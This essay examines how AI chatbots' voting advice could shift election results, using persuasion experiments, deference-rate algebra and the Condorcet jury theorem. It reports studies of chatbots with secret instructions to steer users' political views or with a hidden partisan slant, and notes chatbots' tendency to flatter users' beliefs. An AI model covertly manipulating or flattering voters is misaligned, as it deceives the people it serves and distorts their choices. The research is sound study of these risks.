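Algorithmic monoculture means many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can do harm even if the algorithm never breaks down. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate one from a shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire must take the next name on the same list. If both use their own recruiters, the second firm has a separate ranking, which may avoid a mistake in the first. Under two conditions that common models of ranking can satisfy, there is always an algorithm, more accurate than the recruiters, that both firms would rationally adopt even though they would make better hires on average without it.

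The harm may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2026 follow-up, calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But using different algorithms may not remove the problem. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if every firm had ranked them at random. Some of that gap is legitimate, because competent models should all rank unqualified applicants low.

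Unlike firms, which can't hire the same person, voters can all choose the same candidate, so none of them has to settle for a second choice. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that shared voting advice makes election results worse. The same incentive still applies, though, since each voter may have good reason to use the most accurate adviser, even if the electorate would be better off with more varied sources.

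### What pulls the answers apart

Personalization, such as memory of earlier conversations, makes advice less uniform across voters. Memory had a small effect on ChatGPT's answers in the Algorithms+Elections Project's American study, but the effect could grow as chatbots store more about their users.

However, personalization can make rival chatbots agree about the same voter, as it did for some voters in Japan. When a voter stated no opinion, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to recommend a party more than half the time, while the other models most often named the LDP. But when the voter was wary of an espionage law, all five recommended the JCP more than half the time. Personalization is more likely to make chatbots disagree when they have different information about the voter, for example when someone who has used ChatGPT for years opens Gemini for the first time.

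Chatbots also tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. Hall warns that such an adviser would only confirm people's existing views. That would make it a poor adviser, but it would hardly change vote totals. Flattery is hard to distinguish from advice that correctly matches a voter's policy views. To test for it, researchers could describe to a chatbot two voters with identical policy views and hint that they support different parties. Advice based only on policy would be the same for both. Many voters have no view on an obscure bond measure for a chatbot to flatter, so this tendency would do little to vary the advice there.

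Random sampling adds less variety than one might expect. Miyazaki and Hall used a setting that leaves considerable randomness in the answers, but the web-only Grok still recommended the JCP to about 99 percent of voters who wanted to keep the constitution. Kohli found that neither more randomness nor a reworded prompt made the nine models' errors noticeably more independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. For open-ended requests, though, Schaeffer and colleagues reliably got more varied answers by changing the prompt, which suggests that models can produce alternatives they rarely offer unasked.

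Changing the search tools also made little difference in Japan. Adding X to Grok's web search changed no party's share of the recommendations by more than 2 percentage points. Reiwa gained the most, while the LDP and the JCP lost slightly. But X is one source among many, and two companies' search systems could differ much more than the two versions of Grok did.

The products differed far more in how often they refused. GPT-5 Mini refused to recommend a party in 20 percent of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 3 percent, while Grok never refused. GPT-5 Mini's refusals also depended on the voter's politics, reaching 38 percent for voters who wanted fewer foreign workers. A voter who is refused can open another chatbot, so cautious companies may end up sending undecided voters to the least cautious one.

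## How far voters follow the advice, and what that does to vote totals

However alike chatbots' answers are, they change an election only if voters act on them. The deference rate, written π, is the share of all voters in a contest whose vote simply follows an assistant's recommendation. It is the product of two other shares:

π = (share of voters who ask for a recommendation) × (share of those who adopt it)

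If 10 percent of voters ask and 20 percent of them adopt the answer, π is 2 percent. Surveys put the share who ask at roughly 3 to 7 percent. The share who adopt the answer is largely unknown, because most experiments haven't measured it.

People can vote in line with a chatbot's recommendation without being influenced by it. For just over a third of the German voters in Atkinson and Saproza's test, Gemini named the party they had voted for, although none had seen its advice. A survey that asked people whether they voted as their chatbot suggested would count such coincidences as influence. A better study would record how people plan to vote, then what the chatbot recommends, then how they vote. Researchers could measure how often people switched after getting advice that went against their plan, then subtract the rate of switching among similar people who got no advice.

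Following advice you asked for also differs from being persuaded by a chatbot that argues for one side. Someone who asks how to vote on a water bond wants an answer and may have no opinion to defend. In most experiments, participants didn't ask for a recommendation. They talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, usually just after they had stated an opinion. People who ask for advice might be swayed more easily than these participants were. They might also be swayed less easily, because an ordinary assistant often gives a balanced summary, while the experimental chatbots argued for one side.

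### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. The 2,306 American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). After about six minutes of conversation, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was not huge but was larger than he would expect from campaign ads. The effects were bigger in Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, puts the shift among opposition voters at 10 points or more in many cases.

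The largest shift was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Chatbots moved the opinions of about 500 people who discussed it by an average of roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Professional video ads on policy issues typically shift opinions by about 4.5 points. Most people had presumably heard far less about psychedelics than about Harris and Trump, and had no party line to follow. The result supports the suspicion that chatbots matter most near the bottom of the ballot, though it comes from a single measure.

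A shift on these scales doesn't necessarily change a vote. Someone whose support for a measure rises from 20 to 35 out of 100 will still vote no, while someone who moves from 48 to 52 may switch. So an average shift of 10 points could change many votes or hardly any, depending on how many people started near the middle.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* the same month, reports the largest experiments of this kind. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The leading models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A follow-up to one of the three experiments found that 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained after a month. Most of the effect may therefore fade before a November election if a voter consults a chatbot in September,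 but not if they consult it while filling out the ballot.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of having a conversation with one. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive, which implies that the messages moved opinion by about 7 points. The effect of a single message matters for voting advice because many people will read one answer and stop. However, these messages argued for one side, unlike a typical answer about a ballot measure.

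Newer models are even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, including champion debaters who had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

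That 48 percent is too high to use as the adoption rate in the formula for π, although it resembles one more than any other figure in this research. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, the models argued as hard as they could, and the participants gave their new opinion immediately afterward. Much of the models' advantage came from the quantity of information they could produce. When the researchers limited one to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than the debaters, who by then had been coached. An assistant that answers a question about a bond in six neutral sentences would have much less effect.

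### Persuasion in everyday use

People in survey experiments get paid to talk about politics, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving participants a month to get used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks in August and September 2026.

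One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions. At the end, each person in one of these two groups had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

To express the results as votes, the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote on an imaginary ballot proposal. Eight weeks of covert steering moved the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a margin of error from -1.6 to 3.7 points. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

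The covert chatbot had few chances to steer anyone. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave it more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

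Part of the gap between 1 and 21 points is a matter of timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas a covert mention might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect on opinion was about three times as large, though still under a third of the effect of the open conversation. (These people weren't a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive.)

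The experiment suggests that secret manipulation through an assistant's instructions is less dangerous than survey experiments had indicated. It provides little evidence about π, because the participants were not asking how to vote. Over the eight weeks, the covert chatbot could only try to influence them when a conversation gave it an opening, and a person who uploads a ballot to Claude provides that opening immediately.

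How many people a chatbot reaches matters as much as how strongly it affects each of them. If 3 percent of voters had a conversation as persuasive as the open one just before voting, the vote total would move by about 0.6 points. ChatGPT reaches 44 percent of American adults, so covert steering that moved its users by 1 point would move the total by about 0.4 points. The second figure is less certain, because the data are also compatible with no effect on votes.

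### Slanted and neutral advisers

A chatbot can also affect opinions when people come to it for information. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 299 Democrats and Republicans used GPT-3.5. For some of them, the model had hidden instructions to be liberal or conservative. One task was to divide a city's remaining funds among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Participants proposed a division, got the model's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final version.

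Democrats and Republicans both moved toward the model's political slant. Democrats with the conservative model took an average of 5.7 percent of the budget away from education and gave veterans 5.5 percent more. Republicans with the liberal model added 5.0 percent to education and cut public safety by 6.6 percent. Nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion during this task, which makes it more like requested advice than the debates in other experiments. But it is easy to shift 5 percent of an imaginary budget, and a vote on a ballot measure can only be yes or no. The same influence might therefore flip a few votes and leave the rest unchanged.

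Participants who noticed the slant shifted as much as those who didn't, but this comparison is weak because the two groups may have differed in other ways. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT changed fewer minds when people saw it as politically biased. If that holds for voting advice, a reputation for bias would limit the effect on vote totals, because conservatives who thought ChatGPT leaned left would ignore it, and most of the people who still followed its advice would have voted that way anyway.

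Chatbots designed to be neutral have had little visible effect on votes. *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher) enrolled 1,463 Californians before the 2024 election and gave each of them either the official voter guide for one of three propositions or a chatbot that drew all its answers from that guide. The chatbot helped people answer difficult questions about the measure, but turnout was no higher. The estimated effects on yes votes were 1 point for a higher minimum wage and 9 points each for rent control and tougher criminal penalties. Fewer than 300 people reported a vote on each measure, so the margins of error were 11 to 13 points. None of the estimates is distinguishable from zero, but the true effects could still be large enough to swing a statewide election.

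Semra Sevi and colleagues got a similar result with a chatbot that explained where the parties stood on the issues a user cared about. Their three experiments involved almost 2,900 Americans under 35 with no party affiliation, Macdonald (2026) reports for the University of Toronto. Participants' knowledge of the parties' positions on those issues improved by about 13 percentage points, but their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. In a separate experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, Stanford Impact Labs found that people with an AI voter guide chose candidates closer to their own policy views. The guide must therefore have changed some people's choices, though not necessarily all in the same direction.

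These tools inform voters and leave the choice to them, whereas voting advice applications name a best match, so they better show how people respond to a recommendation. A week before Switzerland's referendum on a new energy law in May 2017, researchers randomly assigned some survey respondents to use one. *The role of vote advice application in direct-democratic opinion formation* reports that this affected how they intended to vote. The application could persuade people to change sides or strengthen a view they already held, depending on their original intention and party.

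*The “opinion matching effect” (OME)* summarizes a meta-analysis of 22 studies of voting advice applications, with over 70,000 users in nine countries, which found significant effects on turnout and vote choice. It also cites a study of the 2006 Dutch election, in which 40 percent of voters used one, with a substantial effect on party choice, especially among the undecided. But people choose whether to use these applications. *A Global Voting Advice Application for the US Election* points out that users tend to be young, highly educated, male and interested in politics. People who look for advice may also be more likely to change their minds whether they get it or not.

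Together, the experiments make it implausible that no voters follow a chatbot's advice, but they do not support the idea that nearly all do. Among people who ask about an unfamiliar contest, a rate anywhere from 5 to 50 percent seems possible. The rate is probably much lower in a race between well-known candidates.

### From recommendations to votes

A little algebra turns π into a change in the result. Let s be the share of followers who would have chosen an option without advice, g the share who choose it because the assistant recommends it, and u the option's share among everyone else. The option's overall share is then:

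without advice: (1 − π)u + πs

with advice: (1 − π)u + πg

shift = π × (g − s)

The votes of everyone else drop out. What remains is the deference rate times the tilt.

Suppose 10 percent of voters ask about a ballot measure and 20 percent of them adopt the answer, so π, the share of all voters who follow the advice, is 2 percent. Half of these followers would have voted yes without the advice, and 80 percent vote yes with it because that is what the assistants recommend to them. The yes share of the total vote rises by 0.02 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. The no share falls by the same amount, so the margin moves by 1.2 points. In an election with a million voters, a net 6,000 people would have switched from no to yes.

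The result is sensitive to every input:

| What changes | π | Shift in share | Shift in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the example above) | 2% | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Only 3% ask | 0.6% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 30% ask | 6% | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Only 5% of askers adopt | 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Half of askers adopt | 5% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Assistants recommend yes to 60% | 2% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Assistants recommend yes to everyone | 2% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
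| 70% of followers would have voted yes anyway | 2% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

California's Proposition 32, the minimum wage measure in the BallotBot experiment, lost by 50.7 to 49.3 percent in 2024. It would still have lost narrowly if the margin had shifted by 1.2 points. With the same 30-point tilt in each direction, π, the share of all voters who follow the advice, would have had to be 2.4 percent to reverse the result. Reversing the 2016 Brexit referendum, which Leave won by 3.8 points, would have required a little over 6 percent. Overturning Tisza's 14.6-point lead over Fidesz in Hungary would have required about 24 percent, far more than the surveys suggest.

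A tilt of 30 points is also much easier to imagine on a ballot measure than in a race between major parties. The margin in Wisconsin's 2024 presidential race was less than a point, but π could have been 10 percent there without changing the winner if assistants mostly told partisans to stay with their party.

Both g and s are easy to get wrong. The value of g is an average over all the assistants, weighted by how many followers each has. If 70 percent of followers use an assistant that recommends yes to nine people in ten, and the other 30 percent use one that recommends yes to four in ten, g is 0.75. The value of s describes only the followers, who may not resemble the electorate. Caucus AI found that young voters and voters of color were the most likely to plan on using a chatbot for political information. If these groups already favored a measure, advice to vote yes would change fewer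 votes than statewide polls suggest.

The formula also assumes that advice doesn't affect turnout. Voting advice applications seem to bring out people who would otherwise have stayed home. If chatbots do too, each of these new voters adds one vote to a side's margin, compared with two for a voter who switches sides.

### Random errors and a common tilt

Much bad advice has no effect on the result because the mistakes it causes cancel out. Suppose 10 million people vote on a measure, 200,000 of them follow an assistant, and the assistant tosses a separate coin for each of them. About 100,000 will be told to vote yes, give or take about 220. If half of the 200,000 would have voted yes anyway, the total barely changes, even though many of them have voted against their own interests.

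If the assistant recommends yes to 80 percent, the yes side gains 60,000 votes, nearly 270 times the random variation. The gain is so much larger because it grows in proportion to the number of followers, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. With a hundred times as many followers, the gain is a hundred times larger and random variation ten times larger.

In a village with 1,000 voters, 20 of whom follow the advice, the same tilt amounts to six votes and the random part to about two. Luck therefore still matters in a village, though it hardly matters in a state or a country.

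The coin tosses cancel out only because each follower gets a separate one. The assistant might instead settle on one answer more or less by chance, perhaps because of which web page it found first, and give it to everyone. The yes side would then gain or lose a full percentage point at the same deference rate.

### Small parties and crowded fields

With more than two options, the lead of option A over option B changes by:

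π × [(g − s for A) − (g − s for B)]

In a crowded primary, this can decide who advances even if π is small. In an invented race with ten candidates, the top two advance to a runoff. The second-placed candidate has 15.0 percent and the third has 14.6. Without the advice, followers would have voted like everyone else, but assistants recommend the third candidate to 35 percent of them and the second to 10 percent. If π is 2 percent, the third candidate gains about 0.5 points on the second and takes the second runoff place.

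Tactical advice could have the same effect. Claude advised the voter in The Philadelphia Inquirer's report to back Karen Bass over Nithya Raman. If many progressives in Los Angeles followed that advice, they helped Bass compete for a place in the top two.

Where parties need a minimum share of the vote to enter parliament, a small shift in votes can also change who governs. Germany's BSW won 4.98 percent in 2025, about 0.02 percentage points short of the 5 percent it needed for seats. Had it entered parliament, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats would not have had a majority together. The BSW would have reached 5 percent if 0.4 percent of voters had followed the advice of AI assistants, and the assistants had recommended the party to 10 percent of those voters when 5 percent would have chosen it anyway.

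Gemini, however, hardly ever recommended the BSW. A small party that assistants never recommend can lose only the votes that followers would otherwise have given it, which is at most a fraction π of its support. At a deference rate of 2 percent, a party on 5 percent loses no more than 0.1 points. If assistants instead recommended that party to 30 percent of followers, it would gain half a point. Small parties near a threshold therefore have more to gain from frequent recommendations than to lose from a lack of them, although a loss of 0.1 points would put a party on 5.05 percent below a 5 percent threshold.

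In Atkinson and Saproza's data, most of Gemini's extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the expert formula matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP, and much of Die Linke's expected share of recommendations went to the Social Democrats. Advice like this would move few votes between left and right, but it could decide which parties on each side survive. Local parties may be in the same position as the neglected small ones. Erikson describes a follow-up in which the Dutch data protection authority found, before the municipal elections of March 2026, that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones.

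### Compared with older cues

Voters have always relied on newspapers, unions, parties or knowledgeable friends to decide how to vote, and in obscure contests some just pick the first name on the ballot. One could object that a chatbot replacing one of these wouldn't necessarily make the result any worse.

The formula already accounts for this, because s reflects how followers would have voted without the assistant, including those who would have taken their opinions from someone else. Suppose all of them used to follow a local newspaper. If the newspaper and the assistant both recommend yes, nothing changes. If the newspaper recommends no, the shift is larger than it would have been among people deciding for themselves. Replacing one source of advice with another leaves the totals roughly unchanged only when the two give similar advice or their differences cancel out.

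Newspaper endorsements can also be powerful. Before the British election of 1997, several newspapers, including the Sun, unexpectedly switched their support to Labour. In *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media*, Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz (2009) compared readers of these papers with similar people who read other papers or none. They estimated that the switch persuaded 10 to 25 percent of the readers to vote Labour. In the worked example above, advice changes the votes of only 6 percent of those who ask for it (20 percent adopt it, with a tilt of 30 points). At these rates, a paper read by a tenth of voters would have moved the total by 1 to 2.5 points, while assistants consulted by the same share would move it by 0.6.

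Even the order of names on the ballot can matter more than that. California draws letters at random to decide the order in statewide races, which creates a natural experiment. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, found that candidates in nonpartisan races gained about 3 percentage points from being listed first. Major-party candidates gained 1 to 3 points in primaries but nothing detectable in general elections. The effects were largest where voters know least, and one would expect the same of chatbots. California also rotates the names from district to district, so no candidate is first everywhere, but nobody does this for the order in which a chatbot presents its options.

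Party labels appear to be the strongest cue. More than nine in ten Democrats and Republicans voted for their own party's presidential candidate in 2024, though it is hard to say how much of that the label caused, since people choose a party partly because they agree with it. On ballot measures, voters can use the positions of interest groups instead. *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia 1994) studied five rival California measures on car insurance. Voters who knew little about the details voted much like well-informed people if they knew which measures the insurance industry supported. A chatbot gives voters the same shortcut when it mentions who is paying for each campaign, as Claude did with the Peralta parcel tax.

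The objection is right about the present, when chatbots probably move fewer votes than a big newspaper once did and, in low-information races, fewer than candidates' alphabetical order on the ballot. It is less convincing about the future. Some voting advice applications already reach up to half of the Dutch electorate, so a single kind of adviser can become very common within a few elections. Newspapers also publish their endorsements, so rival papers and campaigns can answer them. A chatbot gives its advice in private, and a candidate it wrongly describes to thousands of people may never find out.

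### Evidence from the 2026 midterms

Usage data suggest that requests for a recommendation were a tiny share of chatbot use in 2026. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of the American conversations it analyzed, and that only 3 percent of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The share of political conversations rose by about 20 percent in states with primaries in May. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September. On their own platform, about 0.7 percent of conversations in August and September concerned the midterms.

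Only a small share of chatbot conversations are about voting. A noticeable share of voters could still follow chatbots' advice, but these figures don't suggest that voters rely on chatbots en masse to decide how to vote. The Algorithms+Elections Project's results for ChatGPT don't suggest this either.

None of this research traces a midterm result to chatbot advice. The audits from the Netherlands, Hungary, Denmark and Wales don't link any election result to it either, because they recorded what chatbots recommended but not how people then voted. Election returns alone can't show whether chatbots changed a result. A shift of 0.6 points is smaller than the usual error of a final opinion poll, so a race decided by chatbot advice would look like any other close race.

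Only a large experiment could detect such a shift. Suppose researchers encouraged half of their participants to ask a chatbot about a measure, and this raised the share who asked by 30 percentage points. With an adoption rate of 20 percent and a tilt of 30 points, the shares voting yes in the two groups would differ by 1.8 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 12,000 voters in each group, many times the number who reported their votes to Ash and colleagues.

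## Independence of judgment and the Condorcet jury theorem

Even advice that favored no side overall could make an electorate worse at judging facts. Suppose the backers of a ballot measure promise that a new reservoir will cost less than buying water from a neighboring county. This is a question of fact, so if all voters want the cheaper option, those who vote the wrong way have misjudged the costs. The best-known argument for letting a majority decide such a question is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. The theorem assumes that voters make their mistakes independently of one another.

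### The theorem

In the usual modern version of the theorem, voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p, greater than one half, of choosing correctly, and the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

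Take three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time, a little more often than any one of them. The advantage grows quickly in larger groups:

| Number of voters | p = 0.51 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
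| 1 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| 101 | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,001 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The votes behave like tosses of a coin slightly biased toward the truth. Over many votes, the share of correct ones settles close to p, and since p is above one half, the majority ends up correct.

Some of the theorem's assumptions are much easier to relax than independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the majority in a very large electorate is still almost certain to be right when voters differ in accuracy, as long as they are better than chance on average. Enlarging a small group can then make its majority less reliable, however, because the newcomers may be less accurate than the original members.

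### Voters who copy an adviser

*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced two models of majorities whose members are not independent. Its results apply to juries and to machines that work only if most of their components do. In the opinion leader model, which fits chatbots well, each voter copies one common adviser with a fixed probability and otherwise votes on their own judgment. Boland and his colleagues made the adviser exactly as accurate as the voters. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, whose book *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* also covers opinion leaders, later dropped that restriction.

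The probability of copying the adviser is the deference rate, π. A vote is then correct with probability:

if the adviser is right: π + (1 − π)p

if the adviser is wrong: (1 − π)p

Once you know what the adviser recommended, the votes are independent again, so the jury theorem applies to each case separately. If the adviser is right, more than half of the votes are likely to be correct and a large electorate decides correctly. If the adviser is wrong, the electorate still decides correctly as long as (1 − π)p is above one half, which means:

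π < 1 − 1/(2p)

| Voters' own accuracy (p) | Highest deference rate at which a large majority survives a wrong adviser |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2% |
| 0.55 | 9% |
| 0.60 | 17% |
| 0.70 | 29% |

If 1,000 voters decide on the reservoir independently, each with a 55 percent chance of judging its cost correctly, about 550 will vote correctly. The right side still wins if 50 of them copy a wrong adviser, because the other 950 cast about 522 correct votes. If 120 copy the adviser, the right side loses because the other 880 cast only about 484 correct votes.

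Above the threshold, a large electorate chooses correctly when, and only when, its adviser is right, so adding voters no longer helps. If 12 percent of a state's ten million voters follow one assistant, the election result is as reliable as that assistant.

Surveys and experiments on chatbots make a deference rate of up to about 3.5 percent plausible today. At that rate, a wrong adviser could overturn a correct majority only where p is below about 0.52, so for now the danger is limited to questions on which voters would otherwise split almost evenly.

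Following the same adviser can make individual voters more accurate while making the majority less accurate. Suppose that p, the probability that a voter's own judgment is correct, is 0.55, that 12 percent of voters defer to the adviser, and that the adviser is right 80 percent of the time. A typical vote is then correct with probability 0.12 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 0.55 = 0.58, up from 0.55. But the majority, which was almost always right without the adviser, is now right only 80 percent of the time. No single follower has a reason to stop, since anyone who went back to their own judgment would be right 55 percent of the time instead of 80. Kleinberg and Raghavan's two hiring firms face a similar incentive. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, describes a related danger in liquid democracy, where people can pass their vote to someone they consider more capable. A few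 proxies may collect so many votes that the crowd loses its independence.

The thresholds apply to very large electorates, and smaller ones are more likely to err even below them. At p = 0.55 and a deference rate of 8 percent, just below the threshold, each vote has a 50.6 percent chance of being correct when the adviser is wrong. A city with 100,000 voters would still almost always decide correctly, but a town with 1,000 would do so only about 65 percent of the time, because chance variation in the votes can easily erase such a small expected majority.

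The model also assumes that followers are typical voters, although people who ask for advice may know less than others. Even if followers would otherwise have guessed at random while the electorate as a whole was right 55 percent of the time, the threshold would rise only from 9 to 10 percent. Word of mouth could matter more, because someone who never uses a chatbot may copy a neighbor who does. That vote also counts toward π, but a survey of chatbot users would miss it.

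Questions with more than two answers can have a lower threshold. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, considered the worst case, in which a wrong adviser sends all its followers to the strongest incorrect option. They showed that the correct option still wins in a large electorate if:

π < Δ / (Δ + 1)

Here Δ is the correct option's lead over its strongest rival when people rely on their own judgment. With two options, Δ is 2p − 1 and the condition is the same as before. Suppose instead that a county is voting on which of five routes for a rail line is the cheapest. On their own, 30 percent of voters would identify the correct route and 25 percent would pick the most popular wrong route. A deference rate of about 5 percent is enough for a wrong adviser to change the outcome.

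### Correlation and the effective number of voters

Statisticians usually measure dependence by correlation, which is zero for independent votes and one for votes that always match. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that in the opinion leader model, when the adviser and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is π², where π is the deference rate. Two votes are linked only if both voters copied the adviser, which happens to one pair in a hundred when the deference rate is 10 percent.

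Even a correlation of 0.01 has a large effect in a large electorate. By the formula Kohli used for panels of AI models, the effective number of voters in an electorate of a million is 1,000,000 / (1 + 999,999 × 0.01), or about 100. The share of correct votes varies as much from one question to the next as it would with about 100 independent voters.

Yet at p = 0.6 the majority of these million voters is still correct when the adviser is wrong, because 10 percent is well below the threshold of 17 percent. The two results are compatible because variance measures how widely the share of correct votes is spread, while the outcome depends only on whether that share falls below half. When the adviser is right, about 64 percent of the votes are correct, and when it is wrong, about 54 percent are. The share is almost always close to one of these two values, so it varies a great deal without falling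 below half. With 100 independent voters, the share has the same variance but follows a bell curve around 60 percent, and it falls below half about 2 percent of the time.

The effective number of voters can also overstate how reliable a majority is. Suppose p is 0.55, the deference rate π is 12 percent, and the adviser is no more accurate than the voters. The correlation between votes is then 0.0144, and the vote share of a million voters has about the same variance as that of 69 independent voters. The 69 independent voters would decide correctly about 80 percent of the time. The million voters do so only 55 percent of the time, because π is above the threshold and the majority is therefore wrong whenever the adviser is. Comparing π with the threshold is thus a better test of whether the majority is reliable.

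An adviser that is more accurate than the voters produces less correlation, because it errs less often and its errors contribute less to the variation in the votes. In Karge's general formula, the correlation is π²q(1 − q) / (m(1 − m)), where π is the deference rate, q is the adviser's accuracy and m is the average accuracy of the votes after some people have copied the adviser. If the voters' own accuracy p is 0.6, the deference rate is 10 percent and the adviser is right 90 percent of the time, the effective number of voters is about 260, compared with 100 for an adviser only as accurate as the voters.

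### Two advisers

Voters may be safer if they split between rival assistants that make different mistakes. Let p be 0.55 again, and suppose 12 percent of voters follow an assistant, half of them using one product and half another. Each assistant is right 80 percent of the time.

| Which assistants are right | Share of votes that are correct |
|---|---|
| Both | 60.4% |
| Only one | 54.4% |
| Neither | 48.4% |

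The electorate fails only if both assistants are wrong. That happens 20 percent of the time if they always err together, as with a single adviser, but 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent. Spreading the same 12 percent over five independent assistants would reduce the failure rate to about 0.03 percent.

Between these extremes, the chance of failure with two assistants is 0.04 + 0.16r, where r is the correlation between their errors. At the 0.39 that Kohli measured for models from different companies, the chance would be about 10 percent, so a second product would halve the risk. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher average correlation, 0.77, for three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. But Spiro measured error as the gap between a forecast and the outcome, and by that measure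 two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The 0.77 figure therefore probably overstates how often the models would give the same wrong verdict.

Competition between assistants also protects voters less if one product dominates. In the example, more than 1.6 percent of the electorate must follow the smaller assistant for it to offset a mistake by the larger one. If 11 percent of voters follow the first assistant and 1 percent the second, the majority chooses wrongly whenever the first assistant is wrong. The smaller assistant needs a larger share of followers as more voters rely on assistants. If 30 percent of voters defer to one of the two, it needs about 38 percent of them.

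Karge and colleagues treat several perfectly correlated advisers as equivalent to one, so they use a single adviser in their worst-case analysis. When the total deference rate is below the threshold, the number of assistants does not affect a large electorate's decision, because the majority still votes correctly even if every assistant is wrong.

### Separate messages that favor one side

Giving every voter separate advice doesn't help if the advice favors one side. *Social Media and Democracy* (Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman, 2022) analyzes a platform that wants option A to win whether or not it is better. In its example, each voter's own information is right 55 percent of the time. If A is better, the platform tells everyone so. If B is better, the platform tells about 30 percent of voters the truth and tells the other 70 percent that A is better, choosing separately for each person.

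Voters know the platform does this, but they still have reason to believe its message. Someone whose own information favored B, but who then reads that A is better, should give A a 54 percent chance of being better, because the message is more common when it is true. Everybody who gets that message therefore votes for A. When B is better, a single voter would choose correctly 30 percent of the time, while the majority in a large electorate would almost never do so.

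In this example, the voters' errors are independent given that B is better, but the theorem's other condition, that each voter be right more often than not, fails. A chatbot that personalized every answer could still mislead an electorate in this way if its makers or its training gave it a consistent preference. But the platform can't control the outcome if voters' own information is right more than about 71 percent of the time. The example also assumes that every voter receives the platform's messages, which is far from how people use chatbots today.

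### Experiments with crowds

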